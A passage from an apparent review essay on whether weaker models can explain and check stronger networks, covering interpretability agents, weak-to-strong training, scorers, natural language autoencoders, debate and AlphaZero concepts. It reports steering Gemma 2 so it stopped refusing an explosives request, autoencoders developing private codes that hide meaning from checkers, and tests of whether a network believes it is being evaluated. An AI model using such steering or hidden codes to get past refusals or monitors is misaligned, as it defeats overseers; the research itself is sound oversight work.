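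Researchers can also test whether an intervention has broken the network. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B strongly against a direction their system had linked to requests about explosives. The network stopped refusing one such request. It still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request, so the intervention had not damaged its ability to write or removed refusals in general. This is only one case, though, and the controls don't show that the network would ever enter that state without intervention.

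A safer intervention replaces an activation with one that the network computed for another input, as Li and colleagues did with the sentences about Paris and Rome. Real text then produces each value, although the combination may still be new. Switching off an SAE feature is also fairly natural, since most features are inactive on most tokens. But gentler interventions usually have smaller effects, which a weak explainer is more likely to miss.

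### Effects that are hard to read

The evidence for output-side descriptions comes from very short texts. The continuations were at most eight tokens long in Paulo and colleagues' experiments and 25 in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, which used openings such as "I think". Eight tokens are enough for a network to mention fruit but not to carry out a plan. A feature that makes the network choose a slower, safer strategy in a thousand-step task may have no noticeable effect on any single sentence.

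Expert work raises a similar problem. If amplifying a feature changes which lemma a network tries in an advanced proof, an explainer that can't follow the proof won't be able to say what changed, so the effect is as hard to describe as the cause. The prime feature was an easy case because the amplified network wrote a plain statement about factors.

Even in short texts, a feature's effects are harder to describe when it acts through many later steps. Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones, which are closer to the output. VocabProj was also worse at predicting the effects of features in early layers. Because it can describe only what tokens can express, it may also fail on a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

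One reply is that a weak explainer can measure an outcome it doesn't understand. Someone who plays Go badly can amplify a feature in a Go program, have the program play a thousand games, and count the wins. They can test openings and endgames separately to find out where the feature matters. This may be enough for some safety questions. To learn whether switching off a feature stops a network from deleting files, researchers only have to count the files. But researchers couldn't learn what a feature represents from a count of wins, and they would have to know which outcomes to count.

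Paulo and colleagues claim only that the influence of some features may remain easy to explain as networks become more capable. That is plausible, but the features behind a network's most advanced abilities may not be among them.

### Explainers that choose their own experiments

In the work described so far, researchers chose the experiments and the explainer only described the results. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a language model could choose the experiments itself. They wrote over 2,000 functions whose rules they knew and let an agent, a model that can take actions and respond to the results, run each function on inputs of its choice. One function returns the capital of any country, except that it returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An agent that tries only Japan, Mexico and France will describe it as a list of capitals. It has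 to try a South American country, such as Peru, to find the exception.

The best agent did better than methods that received a fixed set of inputs, but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents tended to get the general behaviour right and miss local details. For example, certain numeric functions return noise on an interval between 5 and 20 units long, and an agent that tried 20 random numbers between −128 and 128 would miss an interval of length 10 about 45% of the time. The functions were short formulas, simple operations on text, or rules that a 13B language model followed, so the agents' failures weren't due to their subjects being too capable.

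In 2024, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues extended the idea to neurons in image networks with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. MAIA generates and edits images to find out what a neuron responds to. For example, it can remove the dog from a picture and check whether a "dog" neuron still activates. It used GPT-4V, which was far more capable in general than the image networks being studied. A 2025 successor, OpenMAIA, uses open-source models instead.

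Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a similar agent for language models. It starts with a description of a feature in Gemma 2, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the network. It then uses the failures to revise the description, for up to four rounds. Most of these experiments change the input, and steering the network is optional. For one feature, the original description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised descriptions correctly added that the text had to be informal French.

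The researchers had each model write an original description of a feature and four revised ones, then ranked all five on seven scores. If all five were equally good, a revised description would come first 80% of the time. One came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two stronger explainers were close to the rate expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 36.6% of features, while each round of revision averaged only about 16%. The results therefore don't show that revision usually helps, though they fit the researchers' warning that weaker models may fail to revise descriptions usefully.

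Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give the best evidence of how much skill experimenting takes. They study circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes what it does, plans an intervention to test this, and writes and runs the code. If the result counts against the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. The researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers built from known programs, for tasks such as counting and sorting, with 163 components in total. They tried it with four explainers:

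| Explainer | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Tasks identified | Tasks identified without testing | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 60% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 65% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 69% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 25% | 24% | 62% | 0.71 |

The plan ratings, which cover only 17 components, suggest that the explainers had different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code was reliable, but its tests more often missed part of the claim they were supposed to check. The testing stage added 14 percentage points to Gemini's score but only one to that of Qwen, the weakest explainer, which had the most to gain if experiments could replace ability.

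All four explainers were far more capable in general than the networks they studied, so Qwen's failures don't support the parity claim. They suggest that experimenting takes a minimum level of ability whatever the subject, and that labeling a feature from examples takes less. An older, trusted model might therefore still be useful for explaining newer networks, provided it is already a competent experimenter.

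The result from small networks may also not hold for larger ones. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small networks, got seven wrong. It often mistook signals that were only correlated with the answer for causes of it, an error that interventions are supposed to prevent.

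People can provide some of the missing skill. HyVE comes with ready-made code for common interventions, and Khan and colleagues think that more restricted tools would prevent many of its coding errors. A fixed procedure also ensures that the explainer runs tests. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same problems without HyVE's procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. Claude still identified the task as often as HyVE did. But a standard set of tests works best when people know in advance what kind of answer to expect, and they may not know this for a network with unfamiliar abilities.

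### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak explainer might be useful even if many of its descriptions are wrong, because people could use them to train a stronger one. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the general idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model often did better than its teacher. They measured the improvement like this:

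performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, ordinary training on language tasks recovered about a quarter of the gap. Training that also encouraged the student to be confident when it disagreed with the teacher recovered nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

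Later work supports the basic effect, but not every attempt to strengthen it. In 2024, EleutherAI found it on 21 language datasets with a half-billion-parameter teacher and an 8B student, and reported mostly negative results for changes to the training method. The same year, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a result about why it happens, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For tasks that involve predicting numbers, and under certain assumptions about what the student can learn:

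student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the trained student's average squared difference from the teacher is 0.12, the student's average squared error is at most 0.18. The student improves by failing to copy the teacher's mistakes, so a student that could copy all of them would not improve.

The theorem doesn't cover descriptions in words, but the same idea may apply to them. Suppose a weak explainer labels thousands of features, most of them correctly, and a strong model learns to write descriptions from these labels. If the mistakes are haphazard, the strong model can't learn a rule that reproduces them, and it may instead learn to describe what each feature represents. In a small example of this, the explainer that Li and colleagues trained scored slightly higher than its training labels. That result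 doesn't test whether weak descriptions can train a strong explainer, because the explainer was no stronger than its subject and a language model had written the labels.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the weak explainer always describes number features by their last digits, a student that can recognize primes may learn to give that kind of description too. It would then describe a feature for primes as "odd numbers not ending in 5" even though it could describe it correctly, much as the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* might learn to answer with whatever a person would believe. The student would also be a strong model that people have had little time to test, so using a weak teacher wouldn't remove the need to trust a strong explainer.

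Experiments could remove some of the bad labels before training. When researchers amplify the prime feature, the network writes about factors, not last digits, so even a weak model could detect that the label doesn't match. This test wouldn't catch a wrong label that fitted both the activating text and the text produced by amplification. If the weak explainer often made such mistakes, the student could still learn to repeat them.

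## Can a weaker checker tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Descriptions of a network need checking no matter who writes them, and checking them may take less ability than writing them. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand might require dividing it by two dozen primes, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. If explanations are like this, a strong explainer could propose descriptions and a weaker model that people trust could judge them. The parity claim would then apply only to the explainer, which nobody would have to trust.

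However, a checker has to interpret a description in words before testing it, and a weak checker may interpret it badly, whereas multiplication gives the same answer whoever does it.

### A scorer has to understand the description

Because the score depends on the scorer's predictions, a correct description can score lower than a wrong one if the scorer can't apply it. Suppose a scorer takes "prime numbers" to mean "odd numbers". The correct description gets a balanced accuracy of 0.81 for the feature that is active on primes up to 100. "Odd numbers not ending in 5" is wrong but easy to apply, and it gets 0.85. A researcher who trusted the scores would keep the wrong description. If the researcher also used the scores to train a strong explainer, it would learn to avoid concepts the scorer can't apply.

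The size of the scorer does matter in practice. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-2, according to Atkinson and Feucht, larger scorers simulated neurons better, but even the best fell short of people. Paulo and colleagues later compared three scorers on SAE features. These are the median scores:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
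| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

All three scorers judged the same descriptions, so the differences come from the scorers. Claude, the more capable model, beat the larger Llama only at simulation, the most demanding of the three tests. On the yes-or-no tests, fuzzing and detection, it scored the same or slightly lower. The smaller Llama did worse on all three tests, although its fuzzing and detection figures may be a copying error.

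A lower average wouldn't matter much if the weak scorer still ranked the descriptions correctly, as it would if it took 0.05 off every score. A scorer that fails on particular descriptions does more harm, and these medians don't show whether the smaller Llama did that. Some evidence suggests that a better scorer gives more consistent rankings. On 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude did the simulating, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

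Sometimes a description scores badly because of the test, not the size of the scorer. One of Paulo and colleagues' features is active on the word "plus", and its description mentions conjunctions and simple addition. In simulation, the scorer picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the description scored 0.73. Its embedding score was only 0.43, worse than chance, because the sentence isn't similar in meaning to the description. In general, replacing the usual 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one didn't significantly improve embedding scores.

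### A weaker model that caught GPT-4's mistakes

Checkers can also do work that depends less on predicting activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used GPT-3.5 to test descriptions that GPT-4 had written. They sampled 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had explanation scores of at least 0.8.

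For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers ran these sentences through GPT-2 to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fitted the description.

On average, a neuron was active in 64% of the cases its description covered, and the description covered only 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Descriptions with higher explanation scores did no better on this test (the correlation was −0.1), though the sample included only descriptions with high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

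As with the "stop" feature, random passages seldom reveal that a description is too broad, and Huang and colleagues calculate how seldom. The original scores used only five random passages per neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of all passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five does is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

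If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time. A checker that writes its own examples from the description will probably try 2001 straight away.

GPT-3.5 was less capable than GPT-4 but could still expose GPT-4's mistakes, because GPT-2's activations determined whether each example counted for or against the description. GPT-3.5 only had to generate examples and recognise them. When the researchers checked its sentences by hand, over 95% were valid. Most of the invalid ones involved spelling, since a language model receives text as tokens and has no direct access to their letters. For descriptions involving spelling, the researchers used a short program instead.

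This supports the case for weak checkers, within limits. GPT-3.5 failed mainly where it couldn't apply the concept, and the researchers could write a program to apply it because they knew how to spell. If a description named a concept that no trusted model or person could apply, nobody could write such a program.

Later projects use similar tests on SAE features. *SAGE* (2025) measures "generative accuracy", which is whether text written from a description activates the feature. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), the existing description of a feature was about third-person singular verbs, but text written from it never activated the feature. The feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing sentences with such verbs takes little ability, so even a weak checker could have rejected that description. These projects tested different components and explainers, so they don't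 show whether Huang and colleagues' error rates would hold for other neurons.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predicted the effects of interventions. If a set of neurons represents years, giving them the values they have in "The year after 2000 is" while GPT-2 reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model write 2001. For most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions and scores had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had far more effect, so better neurons did exist. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed GPT-2's behaviour, so some of the failure may be due to studying neurons one at a time.

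This test also requires little skill from the checker, which only has to see whether the network wrote 2001. Designing the test takes more skill, because someone has to find a task whose answer depends on the concept.

### Rebuilding the activation from the words

A natural language autoencoder checks the verbaliser's description by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the subject network's lower layers, so it should be able to represent any concept those layers use. This avoids the problem of a scorer that lacks the concept of a prime, but only by making the checker almost as capable as the subject. Even if the check worked perfectly, it wouldn't show that a weak checker is enough.

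A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the words contain enough information to identify the activation. A passport number, for example, identifies a person without describing them. Similarly, a false description could produce a good reconstruction if the reconstructor had learned which activations it usually goes with.

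*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this difference on a publicly released autoencoder. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the verbaliser's description and eight descriptions from other conversations into activations. The conversation's own description gave the closer match to the real activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in the description so that it mentioned something absent from the conversation. The original gave a closer match than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance.

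The test was generous in one way, because it compared the reconstructor's guesses with the real activation, which a person reading a description never sees. But it may also have been too harsh, because Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own description as true, although verbalisers often make mistakes. If the original claim was already wrong, replacing it with another wrong claim shouldn't make the reconstruction worse.

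Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked at individual claims in the descriptions of another released autoencoder, built on the 7B model Qwen 2.5. A claim is "grounded" if the reconstruction depends on it:

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

The reconstructions from the descriptions were good, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. But of 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed to a false alternative. Rewording a description made little difference, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general topic.

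The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Some of the details may also have been missing from the activations. Simple classifiers trained to read the activations recovered the topic about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6%, after correcting for guessing. If a fact isn't in the activation, the verbaliser can only guess it, and a wrong guess doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

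The problem is more obvious when researchers deliberately start with false descriptions, as they did in training an autoencoder on a Qwen 7B model. After training, its reconstructions explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for an autoencoder that started from ordinary descriptions. Yet a judge model rated more than 99% of the first autoencoder's claims as false. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The ordinary autoencoder also had over 90% of its claims rated false, so these small autoencoders were inaccurate even without the false descriptions.

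Reconstruction can still provide some evidence about which claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens compared with those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

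### Private codes and vague truths

If the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code. The word "red" might come to mean something unrelated to colour, and the reconstruction would still be excellent. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial tasks where the correct descriptions were known. The codes became apparent when a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to affect it.

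Autoencoders for real language models show less sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that rewording had little effect. The words in these descriptions seem to have roughly their ordinary meanings, but the descriptions are often false.

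One remedy is to reward the verbaliser for true claims and penalise it for false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this by having a language model judge the claims against the text. The claims became considerably more accurate. But when they used the judge throughout, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for the last 50 steps of training.

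The reason is easy to see. "The network is processing text" is true of every activation and useful for none. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by the fraction μ of activations it is true of:

I(c) = −log μ(c)

A checker has to reward claims for being informative as well as true, but informative claims are usually the hardest for it to check. A claim that is true of every activation has 0 bits of information, one true of half has 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand has about 10.

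Better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed when a book had been written and what method the network might have used on a maths problem. The descriptions improved on both tests over the first 100 training steps, then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that words useful for reconstruction displaced words useful to people.

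Dingeto's solution is to check a verbaliser's claims directly against the network's activations. The checker is a linear probe, which predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the activations and so is far simpler than any language model. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, to keep chosen facts easy for such probes to read, then used a separate probe to check the claims. This probe scored true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. When Dingeto altered false descriptions to get good reconstruction scores, the probe was still right 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary network fell to 51%.

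So a very weak checker can catch false claims if the network has been built to make them checkable. Building this into Pythia raised its prediction loss by only about 0.01. But someone has to choose the facts before training, so the method wouldn't help with a concept nobody had thought to include. Dingeto's facts were simple ones, such as whether a particular word had appeared in the text.

### What interactive proofs and debate require

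Theoretical computer science offers a more general reason to hope that weak checkers are enough. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions the prover can't predict. It accepts true claims and almost always rejects false ones, however clever the prover is.

In a standard example, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two balls are different colours. The verifier hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so the verifier can become nearly certain that the balls differ without seeing the difference.

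A checker that doesn't know what a prime is could test an explainer in the same way. It could run the network on 20 new numbers, half of which activate the feature, and ask the explainer to pick out that half. An explainer that is consistently right has some way of predicting the feature. But this doesn't test its description, because the explainer might know that the feature stands for primes and still write "odd numbers not ending in 5". To test the description, a separate scorer has to apply it, and a weak scorer can apply it incorrectly.

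Debate adds a second strong model, which tries to find errors in the first one's claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Suppose the first model claims that a feature is active in exactly 300 of 1,024 passages, and the judge has time to check only one. The first model splits the passages in half and states how many of the 300 are in each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so the second model picks a half with a wrong count, and they divide it again. After ten rounds they reach a single passage, and the judge checks the claim about it by running the network.

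Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an impractically long time. The result implies that the judge can be much weaker than the debaters.

The result requires the parties to agree on what the claim means, and descriptions in ordinary language are often too vague for that. The parties do agree in the dispute about 1,024 passages, because the network's activations settle it. But Huang and colleagues point to descriptions such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons contain the phrase "related to". If two debaters disagreed over whether a pizza oven is "related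 to" pizza, the judge would have nothing to check.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in something more exact than ordinary language, such as a programming language. A weak checker could then test a description without understanding it, by running it on thousands of inputs and comparing the results with the activations. For the prime feature, a few lines of code that try each possible divisor would be enough. This makes checking much easier, but a concept like sarcasm has no short program. A long program that predicted the feature perfectly might be no easier to understand than the network.

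Debate also requires that someone can find the error in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which every step looks plausible and one is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. An account of how thousands of features interact could easily have this problem, even if each step would be simple to check once someone pointed it out.

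Finally, a dispute has to end in something the judge can observe. A judge can check a claim about what a text contains by reading the text. Some claims about a network's processing can also be checked by observation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the network got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. A changed answer showed that the mark had influenced the first one, and a judge needs very little ability to see whether an answer has changed.

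Claims about what a network believes are harder to settle in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a test scenario more realistic and found that descriptions mentioned testing less often, as you would expect if the descriptions reflected a belief that the network was being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would be the same if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked. A more capable checker couldn't tell which explanation was right from this result either. Settling the question would require a prompt that looks artificial but gives the network no reason to think it is being tested, or one that looks natural but does give it a reason.

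## Do stronger networks use concepts a weaker explainer cannot grasp?

Nobody can test a description before someone has thought of it. The parity claim therefore depends on whether capable networks use concepts that a weaker explainer can neither recognise nor learn, and on whether those concepts matter to what the networks do. This is hard to study in general-purpose language models, because people would be looking for concepts they themselves lack. Networks that are already superhuman in one field are the closest available test. The best chess programs, for example, are far stronger than any person, and players can test a new idea by playing it.

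### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing only against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned the concepts that human players use. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the scoring formula of the chess engine Stockfish, and wrote code for 116 more. They trained linear probes, like the one Dingeto used to check claims, on up to 100,000 positions. Each probe predicts one concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the activations in one layer.

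Many human chess concepts were easy to predict from the trained AlphaZero network but not from the raw board position or an untrained network. AlphaZero also learned to value the pieces about as chess textbooks do. So a network can be much stronger than the people explaining it and still share many of their concepts.

However, a probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined. For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something the probes did not cover. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm to split the activations into recurring patterns without predefined concepts, and most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. This could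 be an early sign of the alien concepts that Olah expected beyond human level, or AlphaZero may just have found a better way to judge threats than Stockfish's formula.

Newer methods may explain more of what the probes missed. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a relative of the sparse autoencoder to Maia-3, a chess network. The researchers annotated the first 20 features in each layer, an almost arbitrary sample, and found them highly interpretable. But the Maia networks learn to predict the moves people play, so they would be expected to use human concepts.

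### Finding concepts absent from human games

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (a 2023 preprint, published in revised form in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should take about 61% of the points in a match.

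For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction v in the activations that separates the two. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in a worse line, they look for:

the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Keeping ‖v‖₁ small makes the concept depend on few activations. In practice, the inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. If AlphaZero avoids a line because the line contains more of the concept, the inequality is reversed.

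Many of these directions could be familiar ideas, or quirks of a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's preferences in some of those positions and tested it on the others. Students improved much more when trained on the concept's positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student could reach a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

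The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmaster games and found the main directions in its activations, h₁, h₂ and so on. They did the same with AlphaZero's own games to get a₁, a₂ and so on. The novelty score compares how well each set can rebuild v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each minimum is the error left by the best choice of weights β or γ. Suppose v is (1, 2), the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human games is (1, 0), with an error of 4. The best from AlphaZero's games is (0, 2), with an error of 1, so the novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score stayed positive for every number of directions they used. This filter removed another 27.1%.

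A positive score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no person knows the concept. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get a chance to play it. The two sets of games also look broadly similar in how many independent directions their activations span. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.

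### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each player worked on three or four, and no two players had the same set. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the players.

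| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward, where a pawn chases it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour leads to a pawn move that weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

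The grandmasters' improvement may not have come from learning the concepts, though. Unlike the AI students, they had no comparison group that trained on random positions, so players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might have improved just as much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although they think such experienced players do this anyway. The puzzles before and after the lesson were also different, and with only four per concept, a slightly easier set after the lesson could account for a gain.

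The reported standard error also looks too small. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The study is better evidence that the players improved than it is of why they improved.

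If the players did learn the concepts, this is evidence that a weaker explainer can grasp what a stronger network has discovered. The players were much weaker than AlphaZero and had no words for what they were learning. The AI students were weaker too, and their results had a proper control. But the researchers had selected these concepts for being teachable, so the successes don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The concepts also tended to combine familiar chess ideas, such as a queen sacrifice and a weakened king, in unfamiliar ways. A concept with no familiar parts could be much harder to learn.

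The players may also have learned to use a concept without being able to write a description of it that anyone else could use. A grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move without noticing that several puzzles share a concept, and Schut and colleagues say that it may not be clear what two of their examples have in common. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of understanding, in which a person discusses a superhuman chess concept with a model and then predicts whether it is present in new positions.

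People have learned from superhuman programs outside the laboratory too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players improved after superhuman Go programs appeared. But *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people keep a machine's discovery only if they can recognise that it is better, learn it, and pass it on. Its counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level but had not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

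### Language models explaining protein models

Language models have been used to explain protein models, whose abilities differ from their own. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model with eight million parameters, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of the resulting features. Claude had far more general ability than ESM-2 but would presumably have been much worse at predicting amino acids.

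For each feature, Claude received about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, the amino acids on which the feature was active, and information from Swiss-Prot, a protein database curated by experts. Claude wrote a description of the feature and then used that description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

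Claude also had the database information when it made the predictions, which probably made the task easier. If a description said "kinases", Claude could check which of the new proteins Swiss-Prot listed as kinases. One feature was active on a structural motif that Swiss-Prot doesn't label and that occurs in proteins with many different functions, and its description scored lower. But across all features, the scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot label. So Claude could often describe a feature that didn't correspond to an existing label.

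Sometimes a feature looked wrong because the database was incomplete. One feature was active on a motif called the Nudix box, including in a protein where Swiss-Prot listed no such motif. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. A test that treated Swiss-Prot as the truth would have counted this activation as a false alarm, so even a correct description of the feature could have received a lower score.

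Later projects used stronger explainers on larger protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in one layer of ESMC 6B, a six-billion-parameter model. The paper names 11 categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, that account for 16,113 of the features. If each feature has one category, fewer than 2% fall outside these familiar categories. Perhaps ESMC has few unfamiliar concepts, but GPT-5 may also have fitted unfamiliar features into familiar categories, much as an explainer without the concept of a prime might describe a feature for primes as "odd numbers not ending in 5". Biohub's page for the model, *ESMC 6B*, calls the descriptions "human-interpretable", but GPT-5 could describe every feature and still get some wrong.

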